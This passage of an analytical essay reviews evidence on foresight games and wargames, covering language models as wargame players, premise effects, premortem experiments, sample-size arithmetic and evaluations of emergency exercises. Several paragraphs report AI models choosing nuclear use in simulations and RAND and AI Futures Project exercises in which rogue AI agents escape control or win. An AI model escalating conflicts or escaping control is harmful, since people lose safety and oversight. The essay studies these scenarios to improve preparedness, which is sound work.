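Students did not need to resemble the people they played. When they played the governments of Iraq and Syria in 1975, they reached the real outcome nine times out of ten, with Syria releasing more water. But they had a good description to work from, and half the people who only read it also got the answer right. In open-ended games, players have to supply much more of the knowledge themselves. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president wants, but far fewer knew what the head of an AI laboratory can do. Players of Intelligence Rising also struggled to portray Chinese leaders and presidents from the opposing party. Knowing the particular job is therefore likely to matter most when the briefing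 gives little detail.

Seniority is a poor substitute for that knowledge. In the cyber game, 56 per cent of the players had at least 15 years' professional experience, but only 16 per cent described themselves as having nuclear expertise. Lin-Greenberg points out that elected politicians may give more weight to public opinion than the officers in his games did. A proper test would give the same two-sided dispute to 20 groups of officials and 20 groups of students before anyone knew the outcome, then compare their decisions with what happened.

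### Language models as players

Schneider and colleagues needed two years to run their games. Language models can play the same number far more quickly, and researchers have begun to use them as players. Kenneth Payne found that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulations. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, later put models in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. These models kept finding ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

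Other researchers had blamed escalation on the models' training text, which is full of writing about threats and deterrence. League and Dawson suspect that the objective set by the game matters more, but they played each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't tell. Their games also let the models write their own moves, whereas Payne's offered a menu. Until researchers know what drives the escalation, officials should not treat a model's choices as a forecast of what a human government would do. Researchers could have models play the cyber game under all four conditions and compare them with the 115 human teams. A model that used nuclear weapons as often as people did, but mostly when its side was vulnerable, would be a bad stand-in for them.

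League and Dawson still want AI models in wargames because they expect governments to consult AI systems in real crises, and a game is a safe place to find out what advice those systems give. The game has to use the same model, with the same instructions, that officials would use, but the model doesn't have to behave like a person.

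## Does the premise steer players towards problems rather than interventions?

In the drone and cyber games, researchers changed one fact in the briefing, and players' decisions changed too. The premise of a foresight game contains dozens of such facts and may also affect what sort of ideas players have. If a game opens in the middle of a disaster, players could spend their time describing what is going wrong and propose little that would stop it.

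A researcher could test this by giving two groups of similar players the same roles, instructions and time but different premises. The first group's premise is that the crisis has begun, and the second group's is that it has not happened yet. If the first premise steers players towards problems, the first group should write a larger share of problem statements, which describe the effects of the crisis, and a smaller share of interventions, which would prevent it or change its course. A single game full of problems can't show that the premise caused them, because players may describe problems whatever premise they get.

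### Three skews that look alike

A game's output can lean towards problems rather than solutions, personal adaptation rather than systemic change, or response rather than prevention. In the water exercise, where criminals shut down a city's only treatment works, players might write any of the following.

| Contribution | Type | Who would act | Would it prevent the shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital has cancelled dialysis | Problem | Nobody | No |
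| I have filled the bath and am sharing the water with next door | Intervention | One household | No |
| The mayor should send the tankers to the hospital first | Intervention | City government | No |
| The company should take its control computers off the internet | Intervention | Water company | Yes |

A game can have one of these skews without the others. For example, if every player proposed sending tankers, every proposal would be a systemic solution, but none would keep the criminals out next time.

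### How a crisis premise could cause them

The most obvious way the premise could steer players is by starting play after the crisis has happened. A player who suggests taking the control computers off the internet is too late, and the facilitator will probably move on. This would push players towards response and away from prevention, but it gives them no reason to stop proposing solutions, since there is plenty to do about a city without water. Crimson Contagion started 47 days after the first American case, which had this effect on testing.

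Injects could also steer players towards problems, because they usually bring bad news. In RAND's Day After exercises, Smith and colleagues write, the second turn takes the crisis in a new direction, "usually for the worse". Players then have to take in a new problem, and their earlier answers may no longer apply. But bad news can also prompt a decision, as when the mayor in the water exercise gave the hospital priority because of the bulletin about dialysis.

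Social psychologists have also found that people look for explanations of negative events more than of positive ones, according to *When do past events require explanation?* (Bruckmüller, Hegarty and colleagues, 2017). The review covers past events, but a premise asks players to treat an imagined event in much the same way. Players who are busy explaining a disaster may run out of time to propose anything. Understanding the cause may also help them find a remedy, so the urge to explain could steer players towards either problems or interventions.

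Players' roles limit what they can do in the game. RAND's players could only advise the president, and they chose among courses of action offered by their imaginary staff. World Without Oil's players wrote as themselves about their own lives, so they could buy a bicycle but not run a bus network. This would explain a skew towards personal adaptation even if the premise were cheerful. A designer who wanted proposals for the bus network could keep the oil shortage and give some players the job of running the buses.

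### Evidence from the games

World Without Oil is the game usually suspected of steering players towards problems, but its players did offer solutions, mostly small and personal ones. Jafari Naimi and Meyers had no comparison group playing under a different premise, so their study cannot show how much the framing alone contributed.

The instructions may have mattered too. ITVS described the game as a way for people to imagine the events of an oil shortage, document them and "innovate solutions", so players who only imagined and documented had done most of what the organisers wanted. Superstruct had a darker premise, the collapse of humanity, but its organisers asked directly for new ways of organising and got more than 500. The two games differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that what organisers ask for matters more than how bad they make the future.

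The length of a game may matter too. Eklund told Santa Clara Magazine that players of World Without Oil hit rock bottom two-thirds of the way through, around day 21 of 32, and only then began to imagine adapting. If the organisers had closed the site on day 20, the same premise would have produced a much gloomier record. A tabletop exercise that lasts an afternoon may end before its players reach that point. However, the organisers of World Without Oil had also eased the crisis by the end, so time may not be the only reason for the shift.

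RAND's exercises, by contrast, led its analysts to identify seven capabilities to build and five plans to write, even though players began in the middle of a cyberattack and the situation then got worse. Besides the shutdown switches and back-up systems, players wanted ways to deter other countries from taking advantage of the chaos. They also wanted ways to attack the rogue AI agents, from isolating one data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They asked for rules of engagement for fighting an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks, and for a plan to keep AI research going during an attack so that it could produce better defences.

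All 12 items are interventions, so the crisis premise did not leave players stuck on problems. But every item would help mainly after the agents had escaped, and none would make a developer less likely to lose control of them. RAND chose this skew towards response deliberately. Smith and colleagues think the American government is unlikely to deal with very advanced AI mainly by making policy in advance, and expect policy to develop through crises, so they asked what officials would wish they had when a crisis came. That is a reasonable question, but the answers don't show that experienced officials considered prevention and rejected it.

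In some runs, RAND's facilitator brought prevention back in by asking players to backcast, which meant working out what someone could have done beforehand to prevent the events or soften their effects. In two exercises, this led players to discuss building shutdown switches into a wide range of networked products. They raised concerns about security and civil rights, and doubted whether the government could work with so many manufacturers. A real legislature would hear the same objections, but an adviser in the middle of an attack might well dismiss them. Backcasting moved the discussion to the time before the crisis, but the switches were still meant for use during one.

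The report on the exercises combines the output of all four runs, so readers cannot tell which ideas came up only with backcasting. Even a breakdown by run would be hard to interpret, because the groups differed greatly in seniority and RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between runs.

Intelligence Rising came closer to a before-and-after comparison. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the designers gave the online version a set of "concerns", harms from AI products that players can try to reduce, but players still had to think up their own policies. In 2023 the designers introduced a "policy tree" based on recent research about how to govern advanced AI. The published review of 43 games excludes games that used the policy tree.

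Leaving those games out kept the reviewed games consistent, but comparing the two sets would have been informative. If players given the tree had passed more safety policies, that would suggest government teams fell behind partly because they lacked ready ideas. Even then, a player who picks a licensing scheme from a prepared tree is using the designers' intervention, so only the policies that players invented or combined should count as their output. The facilitators also noticed that players became more knowledgeable about AI safety over the years, which would have improved the later games anyway.

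Someone who played in two runs of the AI Futures Project's exercise described opposite outcomes under different premises. In one, the United States had a government that was unusually competent and worried about AI and led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had the competent and worried government while everyone else behaved roughly as players expect them to, and the AIs won easily.

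The premise may have decided the result, but two games are too few to tell. Even if the premise made no difference and each side had an even chance of winning, two games would end in opposite ways half the time. The first premise also contained the most important intervention, the pause, so its success is better evidence for the designers' idea than for the players' inventiveness. Finally, the hypothesis is about what players proposed, not who won, and players in the losing game may have had just as many ideas.

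### Experiments on imagined failure

The nearest controlled evidence comes from the premortem, a planning method in which team members imagine that their plan has already failed badly and each write down reasons for the failure. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 Harvard Business Review article, *Performing a project premortem*. According to the article, people become 30 per cent better at correctly explaining an outcome if they imagine that it has already happened.

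This often-repeated figure overstates what the study behind it found. *The premortem*, by Collins, compares Klein's version with the original 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. In that study, people who took an outcome as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. They also counted only explanations, so the study does not show whether people would propose more remedies.

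*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) tested the method on 178 students, who were divided among five conditions and given a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Collins reports that students who imagined the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed pros and cons, or only cons. When the students then wrote solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Imagining failure evidently did not discourage them from thinking of remedies, at least when asked. But confidence is a poor measure of a remedy, since a student can feel reassured by a bad one.

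A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, did measure quality. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Every team considered the same project, fitting a torpedo with a fuse that would set it off near its target instead of on contact. Some teams brainstormed about risks and the others did a premortem. After 45 minutes, each team handed in its list of risks and its recommended changes to the plan.

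A panel of senior academics scored the lists without knowing which method produced them. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to spot the unexpected problem that had occurred in the real project the exercise was based on.

This result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that a bad premise crowds out solutions. Teams that started from a failure came up with better interventions than teams that did not. But the experiment was small, with at most 25 teams, and the engineers controlled the plan they were discussing, unlike a citizen in an oil shortage.

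A premortem also differs from most foresight games because people look back from an imagined failure to its causes, which leads them naturally to prevention. Players in a tabletop exercise are inside the crisis and look ahead to what comes next. These experiments therefore test backcasting more closely than ordinary play. They show that a disaster in the premise does not stop people from proposing good interventions when the organisers ask them to look backwards.

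Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports the largest test of whether bad and good premises have different effects. She ran four studies with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, in which a total of 2,345 people made predictions about basketball or fantasy football, set health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and listed reasons. Others imagined doing well (a "preparade"), imagined the outcome without being prompted towards success or failure, or did nothing. Everyone could then try to improve their results, for example by doing more research or changing a prediction.

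The people who imagined doing badly were less overconfident, but they were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. A gloomy premise could plausibly reduce interventions this way, because people can't propose much about things they don't control. This mechanism seems real, but the researchers found no difference between the groups in whether people took action in these studies.

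Players of a foresight game may respond differently from Gandhi's participants, who were explaining their own failures, because people like to protect their pride. Nobody playing the water exercise caused the shutdown, so the players have less reason to make excuses. A cause outside a player's control may also be what a systemic intervention should address. A householder cannot secure the treatment works, but if the cause is that "the company left its computers exposed", the company can fix it.

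In *Premortem*, a smaller study, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students an email from their university's IT department asking them to change their passwords within five days because of a possible security breach. Some students imagined that this plan had completely failed, some that it had completely succeeded, and some did an unrelated task. Only those who imagined failure differed from the unrelated-task group in how much their confidence changed. All the students then wrote solutions, which would test the hypothesis most directly, but the researchers left analyzing them to later studies.

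A premise can also change what players believe. In experiments from the 1970s, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), people read short accounts of events such as a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Fischhoff gave some readers an ending, either the true one or a false one. In both cases, they judged that ending more likely than readers who had not been given one, and they changed their minds about which facts in the account mattered. They were largely unaware of these changes.

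Players know that a premise is fiction, so the effect on them may be weaker. Still, an organiser who tells players that criminals have shut the treatment works, and then finds that they consider such an attack likely, may be measuring the effect of the briefing. How this affects their proposals is unclear. People who think an attack is likely have more reason to prevent it, but people who see it as inevitable have less. Fischhoff asked his readers for probabilities, not ideas, so his results don't show which effect a premise would have.

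### Asking for solutions

Klein's original procedure ends with the project manager going through the list of reasons and looking for ways to strengthen the plan. In one case from his article, a previously silent member of a military software team said during the premortem that the program would not run well on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it, and the imagined failure gave them a reason to bring it up.

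McDermott (2023), writing for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has the team list what could go wrong, then gives each person two minutes to answer "What can I do to reduce chance of a fiasco?" She wants to avoid ending "on a note of doom and gloom". This step is easy to add to a foresight game. A designer should think about the wording, though, because "What can I do" invites personal actions, and a game that already tends to produce ideas like bicycles and vegetable gardens would probably get more of them. Asking "What should the transport department do?" would produce a different list.

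When organisers ask for remedies, people seem to supply them. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams (68 people) that did a premortem early in a year-long video game project. On average, each team gave 17.8 reasons why the project might fail and 16.7 ways to reduce the risks. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complicated, with too many levels or branching stories, yet few teams simplified their designs. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether they would have simplified even less without the premortem. But listing solutions alongside problems clearly doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. Officials likewise neglected testing and staffing after the pandemic exercises.

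Another approach separates gloomy ideas from hopeful ones. The blog Farnam Street describes a version in which one group imagines that a project was a disaster and another that it was a great success. Members first work alone, writing down reasons or a story in as much detail as they can. The groups then read out their lists, and the team uses both to improve the plan.

In a foresight game, some groups of players could explain how the city lost its water in the attack, and others how it kept its water. Groups explaining the success could hardly avoid interventions, since they would need to say what somebody did. They would also be biased. In Gandhi's studies, people who imagined success were more confident and gave more reasons within their control, so these groups may credit the mayor with a success that depended mostly on luck. Farnam Street's method uses each group's list to correct the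 other's, but Farnam Street does not test whether this works better than asking one group for both lists.

### A test of two premises

None of these experiments used a foresight game, and none of the games compared two premises while holding everything else constant. A decisive test would run two versions of the water exercise. In the first, the criminals shut the works this morning. In the second, the police warn that the same criminals will probably try within the year. The city, the roles, the length of play and the facilitator's instructions would stay the same, and the organisers would assign both players and premises to games at random.

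At the end, every player privately writes one point that the city ought to hear. The question has to be neutral, because "What went wrong?" or "What should the city do?" would steer players towards problems or interventions. Somebody then removes clues to which version was played, such as "this morning" and "if they attack", and two coders sort the points into problem statements and interventions without knowing which version each came from. The organisers also need to decide before play how to classify mixed points such as "The hospital has no water, so the council should buy a tanker", most simply by counting anything that includes an action as an intervention.

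Suppose the organisers want to be able to detect a difference between 70 per cent problem statements in the crisis version and 50 per cent in the other. They accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and they want an 80 per cent chance of detecting it if it is real. The standard formula for the number of independent contributions per version is

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5))² ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

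Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance, and 0.6 is the average of the two shares.

Players in the same game are not independent, because they hear the same discussion. If the correlation between contributions from the same game is 0.1 and each game has ten players who write one point each, the organisers must multiply the number by

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

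They then need about 177 contributions per version, which takes 18 games per version, or 36 games and 360 players in all. That is a lot of work but feasible. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran 43 games in four years, and 36 games in RAND's two-hour format would take only 72 hours of play.

The same arithmetic shows why one enormous online game per version would not do. If the correlation in World Without Oil was also 0.1, its 322 contributors carried about as much information on this question as

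322 ÷ (1 + 321 × 0.1) ≈ 10

independent players. The real correlation may be higher, since players read one another's reports for a month. Adding thousands more players to the same game would hardly help. Players could write their points before any discussion, which might bring the correlation close to zero and the requirement down to about ten games per version. But that would test only the briefing and would miss any effect of the injects and the conversation.

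The test would work less well for the other two skews. Only interventions can be personal or systemic, and with these shares there would be about 53 interventions in the crisis version and 88 in the other, too few to detect a similar difference reliably. More prevention in the second version would also prove little, because the designers would have made prevention possible only there. The comparison would be fairer if both versions ended with the same backcasting question, asking what someone should have done a year earlier.

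The organisers could also vary the question without adding games, by running nine games with each combination of premise and question. The question would be either neutral or a direct request for solutions. Each comparison would still have 18 games on each side, which is enough to show whether the premise or the request has the larger effect, unless the effect of one depends heavily on the other. The premortem studies suggest that the request will have the larger effect. If so, a designer who wants interventions can keep the disaster premise and ask for solutions in the last ten minutes.

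## How has usefulness been measured, and what do controlled studies show?

Trainers often judge a course on Donald Kirkpatrick's four-level scale: whether people liked it, what they learned, whether they then behaved differently, and whether results improved. Foresight games need a longer scale because they can produce ideas and plans as well as trained people. The table lists measures from weakest to strongest, with examples from the water exercise.

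| Measure | In the water exercise | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Nine players in ten enjoyed the day | They might have enjoyed a good talk as much |
| Self-reported learning | The mayor's staff say they now understand the plan | They may have it wrong |
| Test before and after | More players know how many tankers the neighbouring towns own | The first test may have prompted them to look it up |
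| Ideas rated by outsiders | Engineers rate the players' proposals | They may prefer familiar ideas |
| Changed plans | The hospital buys an adaptor | It may have been about to buy one anyway |
| Performance in a real event | The tankers connect within the hour | The staff may have coped well for other reasons |

The measures are ordered by how close each comes to a benefit outside the game. The choice of comparison matters just as much. A knowledge test with a randomly chosen comparison group can be better evidence of a game's effect than performance in a real emergency for which everyone had some practice.

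### What players say

Ghiga and colleagues report that every participant in PIPDeploy, the World Health Organization's vaccine exercise, found it relevant to their professional objectives. The players were officials in charge of pandemic vaccines, so an exercise about delivering them was almost certain to seem relevant. The designers had added leaderboards, time pressure and animated videos to keep players motivated, and satisfaction is a fair test of whether those features worked. But a lecture on the same subject might have been rated just as relevant.

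Self-reported learning is a little more informative. *What components of emergency preparedness exercises improve healthcare practitioners' emergency response learning?* examines what British health staff thought they had learned from Emergo Train, a widely used low-cost simulation of a major incident, and which parts of it helped. Such answers can help designers decide what to keep, but they can't establish that anyone learned anything, because a nurse may feel confident about a rule and still apply it wrongly. The evaluation of EVOKE, the World Bank's online game, had the same limitation.

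### A role-play with a test before and after

World Climate is a mock United Nations climate negotiation. It is a teaching role-play built around a scientific model, so it is related to the games in earlier sections but not typical of them. Players form six delegations, such as China or the European Union, and pledge emissions cuts. A facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, a computer climate model that projects warming by 2100. The first-round pledges always fall short of keeping warming well below 2°C, so the delegations negotiate again.

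Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed players shortly before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. Of the 2,042 players, 42 per cent returned a usable pair of surveys. Some questions tested factual knowledge. Even if emissions stop rising, carbon dioxide keeps building up in the air for as long as emissions exceed what the oceans and plants absorb. The share of players who understood this rose from 33 per cent to 50 per cent, and the share who knew that people are the main cause of climate change rose from 74 per cent to 85 per cent.

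The researchers also scored feelings and intentions from 0 to 1. The score for urgency, which combined worry, fear, anger and similar feelings, rose from 0.74 to 0.79. To judge the size of that change, they divided it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely players' scores were spread:

(0.79 − 0.74) ÷ 0.13 ≈ 0.38

The average player felt more urgency after the game than about 65 per cent of players had felt before it. This was the largest of the six changes measured. The smallest, for hope, was 0.20.

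These gains are modest, but they are unlikely to have come only from enthusiasts. About 44 per cent of the players attended because a course unrelated to climate change required it, and their gains were similar to those of the volunteers. It is less certain that the game caused all of the gains, because there was no comparison group. The researchers acknowledge that the first survey may have drawn players' attention to the points that mattered. Members of the project team also ran 29 of the 39 sessions, and players who like a facilitator may give the answers they think the facilitator wants.

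Rooney-Varga and colleagues found much larger gains among the third of players who started with the lowest scores, and concluded that the game worked well for people who knew or cared little. Some of that gain would have happened without the game, and a comparison group would have helped show how much. People's answers vary from day to day, and some players were in the bottom third because they had answered unusually low that day, so their next answers would tend to be higher. Scores in the top third should tend to fall for the same reason, and that group's intention to act did slip from 0.97 to 0.95. This effect cannot explain the rise in the overall average, but it probably inflates the gains of the players who seemed to benefit most.

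### The same test with a placebo

*Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* (Muradova and Beauvais, 2025) adds the missing comparison group. It tests an online text game in which people play alone as their future selves, about a hundred years from now, and make choices during fires, floods, droughts and food shortages. The game takes less than about 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned 1,738 people in Britain and 1,290 in the United States to play either this game or a placebo, a fantasy adventure in which a hero fights winged beasts.

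The climate game had strong emotional effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, players' empathy and concern were 0.26 higher than the placebo group's in Britain and 0.21 higher in the United States. Players also felt sadder and more helpless. But they were no more likely to believe that the climate is changing or that people are causing it, or to support taxes on fossil fuels. In Britain, about 49 per cent of climate game players were willing to sign a climate petition, compared with about 48 per cent of the placebo group.

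Surveying players before and after a game isn't enough to show that the game changed them. British players of the climate game said afterwards that they intended to talk about climate change more often than they had planned to before. Without a placebo, the researchers could have credited the game, but people who played the placebo game, about fighting winged beasts, reported a similar increase. The increase was only 0.05 points larger in the climate group on a five-point scale, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Muradova and Beauvais think the rise in both groups came from a short text about climate change that everyone had read first.

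The researchers also argue that the game had no overall effect because two opposing effects offset each other, with empathy strengthening players' beliefs and something else, perhaps hopelessness, weakening them. This is possible, but they did not randomly assign empathy, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the overall result. Every storyline in their game ended badly whatever the player chose, whereas World Climate involves other people and lets players try again and see the forecast improve. The placebo study shows that a game can affect people deeply without changing what they believe or support, but not that World Climate has no effect.

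### When a game teaches something false

Even a real change in belief can leave players worse informed. Suppose the best available estimate is that the water works has a 5 per cent chance of being successfully attacked in the next ten years. The average player says 3 per cent before the exercise and 20 per cent after spending a day without water. The organisers could truthfully report that awareness had risen by 17 percentage points, but the average player's estimate would have gone from 2 points away from the best estimate to 15 points away. The city might then spend money on guards that it should have spent on replacing old pipes.

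World Climate has some protection against this because its climate model, C-ROADS, closely matches historical records and larger climate models. If the model is right, players who come to accept its results are learning. The questions about carbon dioxide also have right answers, unlike the questions about urgency. Rooney-Varga and colleagues found that players' intention to act rose with their feelings of urgency and hope, but not with their gains in knowledge. As they point out, this is useful to anyone who wants to motivate people, but it also means that a moving game with a false premise might motivate people just as well.

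Most foresight games have no tested model behind them. Players who left Intelligence Rising expecting AI to advance as quickly as it had in the game turned out to be better informed, but evaluators using a questionnaire on the day could not have distinguished them from players whom a game had misled. Evaluators should measure how close players' beliefs are to the best available answer, as well as how much those beliefs changed. Where nobody knows the answer yet, they can record players' probabilities and score them once it is known.

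### Ideas and plans

Scores for ideas are more useful if the judges don't know where the ideas came from. The judges in Gallop and Bischoff's premortem experiment didn't know, so the experiment can show that, in their opinion, one method produced better ideas than another on the same problem. Waddington's assessment of EVOKE's winning plans was less rigorous, because he knew their source and had no plans from another method to compare them with.

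Changed plans rank higher than good ideas because ideas are of little use until somebody adopts them. New Taipei's rewritten reopening rules count as a changed plan because the city put them into practice. The next steps after the World Health Organization's exercises in four countries do not count yet, because Chugh and colleagues list them as proposals. A changed plan can show that an exercise had influence if somebody can trace the change to a moment in play, but showing that the new plan is better usually takes a real event or a further test.

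### Reviews of health and disaster exercises

There is more research on health and disaster exercises than on other foresight games, and three reviews bring much of it together. This research also covers live drills, in which staff practise their emergency response instead of discussing it.

*What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviews 86 studies, 65 of them from the United States. Shortly after an exercise, participants knew more about emergency procedures and felt more confident and competent. Organisations most often reported finding gaps in their plans. Only a few of the studies looked at lasting effects on people's work or on a real emergency, and the review could not establish whether the early gains persisted.

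Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, started with 16,766 records and kept 29 studies. Most were of live exercises and only three were of tabletop exercises, although the researchers write that most exercises worldwide are tabletops. Evaluators relied heavily on questionnaires, observation and checklists. Nine of the 29 studies were reports or case studies, and two were randomised trials. One of the trials tested a three-day course in Haiti that combined disaster training with mental health support, which is quite different from a foresight game.

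Mahdi and colleagues' evidence does not justify their claim that there is "no doubt" that simulation exercises are an excellent tool for improving disaster response. They acknowledge that there is no evidence of a long-term benefit to public health preparedness, and in the other randomised trial the simulation did worse than a different teaching method.

*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) is a review of ways to improve exercises, so it excluded studies that reported only outcomes. Of the 15 included studies, ten evaluated a single exercise, usually with a survey of participants and the developers' own reflections. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. Researchers often failed to explain their own part in the exercise, which matters when the people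 who built it also evaluate it.

These weaknesses all bias the results in favour of the exercises, because organisers choose what to ask, ask it when enthusiasm is highest, and have little reason to publish a failure. The reviews are good evidence that exercises leave people feeling better prepared and help organisations find gaps, but poor evidence of what happens in a real emergency.

### The Manchester Arena attack

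On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester, and another 116 needed hospital treatment. By chance, local health services had held two large exercises about two months earlier that tested a new plan for sharing casualties among the region's hospitals. Exercise Elsa, on 22 March, was a one-day tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders, with about 400 imagined casualties. Exercise Socrates, a week later, used the Emergo Train system to simulate a bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport in real time, with 187 casualties.

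*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed health staff who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks. Of the 86 who replied, 79 had worked on the Manchester response. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. Staff who had taken part in an exercise thought their own training had prepared them better, but this was the only one of 18 ratings on which the two groups differed. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 comparisons, so it is probably real even with 18 comparisons. The groups gave similar ratings to their own performance (4.06 and 3.94) and to their organisation's command and co-ordination.

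The interviews are more persuasive. Skryabina and colleagues spoke to 21 Manchester responders, 13 of whom had taken part in the exercises. The casualty plan was still in development, but managers used it on the night. One responder said they would not have done so without the confidence they gained from Socrates. The plan set how many patients each hospital would receive, so ambulance controllers did not have to call hospitals to ask for space. Another responder kept operating theatres free for patients with head injuries, which they had not known to do before the exercise. Staff had also used the weeks between the exercises and the attack to fix some basic problems with supplying blood.

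These accounts trace particular changes from an exercise to a real event, which very few evaluations do. Skryabina and colleagues judge the exercises effective on all four of Kirkpatrick's levels, but they go too far in calling their findings "strong objective evidence". The evidence for all four levels came from staff describing their own experience at least two and a half months later. Several responders believed the changes had saved lives, but the researchers did not compare patients' survival or waiting times with those after any other attack. Three of the five researchers had worked for the government department that delivered the exercises, though not on the teams that ran them.

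The similar ratings also don't prove that the exercises made no difference. Everyone in Manchester worked under the same new plan that night, including those who had never practised it, and some who had missed the exercises were glad to have a colleague beside them who had attended. If an exercise improves the whole system, comparing individuals within it will miss most of the benefit. It would be better to compare patients' records from cities that had and had not practised. The survey also went to people who responded to two attacks in London that year, but only seven of them replied.

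The study gives less support to tabletop exercises than to live ones. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, the live exercise, 24 said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa, the tabletop exercise. The numbers are small, and most respondents had hands-on roles, which Socrates let them rehearse. Both exercises were also very recent, and one responder, who had panicked for a few minutes before falling back on the training, was unsure that this would have worked six months later.

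### The comparison with something cheaper

Even if a game is certain to have some benefit, it may not be worth the time it takes. Suppose the water exercise takes up 30 people for eight hours and the organisers spend 160 hours preparing it, for a total of 400 hours of work. In the same number of hours, two engineers could spend five weeks inspecting the treatment works and the hospital's pipes. They might find more faults than the players did but miss the mismatched hose fitting, which the players found because the hospital's manager was in the same room as someone who knew about the tankers. Testing whether the game is worth the time requires comparing it with the inspection, or with a briefing, a written report or a forecasting exercise that takes as many hours of work.

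Researchers have compared these exercises with alternatives for a few narrow purposes. Green and Armstrong found that role-playing a dispute predicted decisions better than simply reading about it. For training, the most direct test in these reviews is a randomised trial, which Mahdi and colleagues list as a study of 60 nurses in Lucknow, India. Nurses taught through case-based learning, in which students discuss example cases, did better on multiple-choice tests about handling disasters than those taught through simulation exercises. A written test may suit what people learn from discussing cases, and it would miss skills such as co-ordinating under pressure. But if the aim is for staff to know the rules for sorting casualties, organisers have little reason to pay for a simulation.

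Low-cost simulations can produce many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises, including practice in teamwork and decision-making, according to a review by Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*. This helps a hospital choose between low-cost and full-scale exercises, but not between an exercise and a good briefing. Rooney-Varga and colleagues suggest comparing World Climate with traditional ways of communicating, but they did not do so themselves.

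Whether exercises are useful matters most where there is little money for health. The Cook Islands has a very limited national health budget, and after the World Health Organization's exercise there, one proposed next step was to work out which preparedness activities would bring enough benefit to deserve funding. That assessment should include exercises.

AI wargames have had even less testing. There seems to be no published evaluation that compares people who played one with people who did not, although researchers have promised an evaluation of Intelligence Rising. Organisers could make this comparison without turning anyone away by randomly assigning half of the people who sign up to play this month, and the other half to spend the same number of hours reading and discussing a briefing, then play next month. Before the second half plays, everyone would answer the same questions. Some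 should have known answers, such as whether the US government has ever forced a company to withdraw an AI model, and others should ask for probabilities.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as 0.38, the biggest change in World Climate, the organisers would need this many people in each group:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.38² ≈ 109

That is about 11 games of ten players, plus an equal number of people reading the briefing. More people would be needed if players in the same game influence one another. The 43 reviewed games of Intelligence Rising had at least 400 players.
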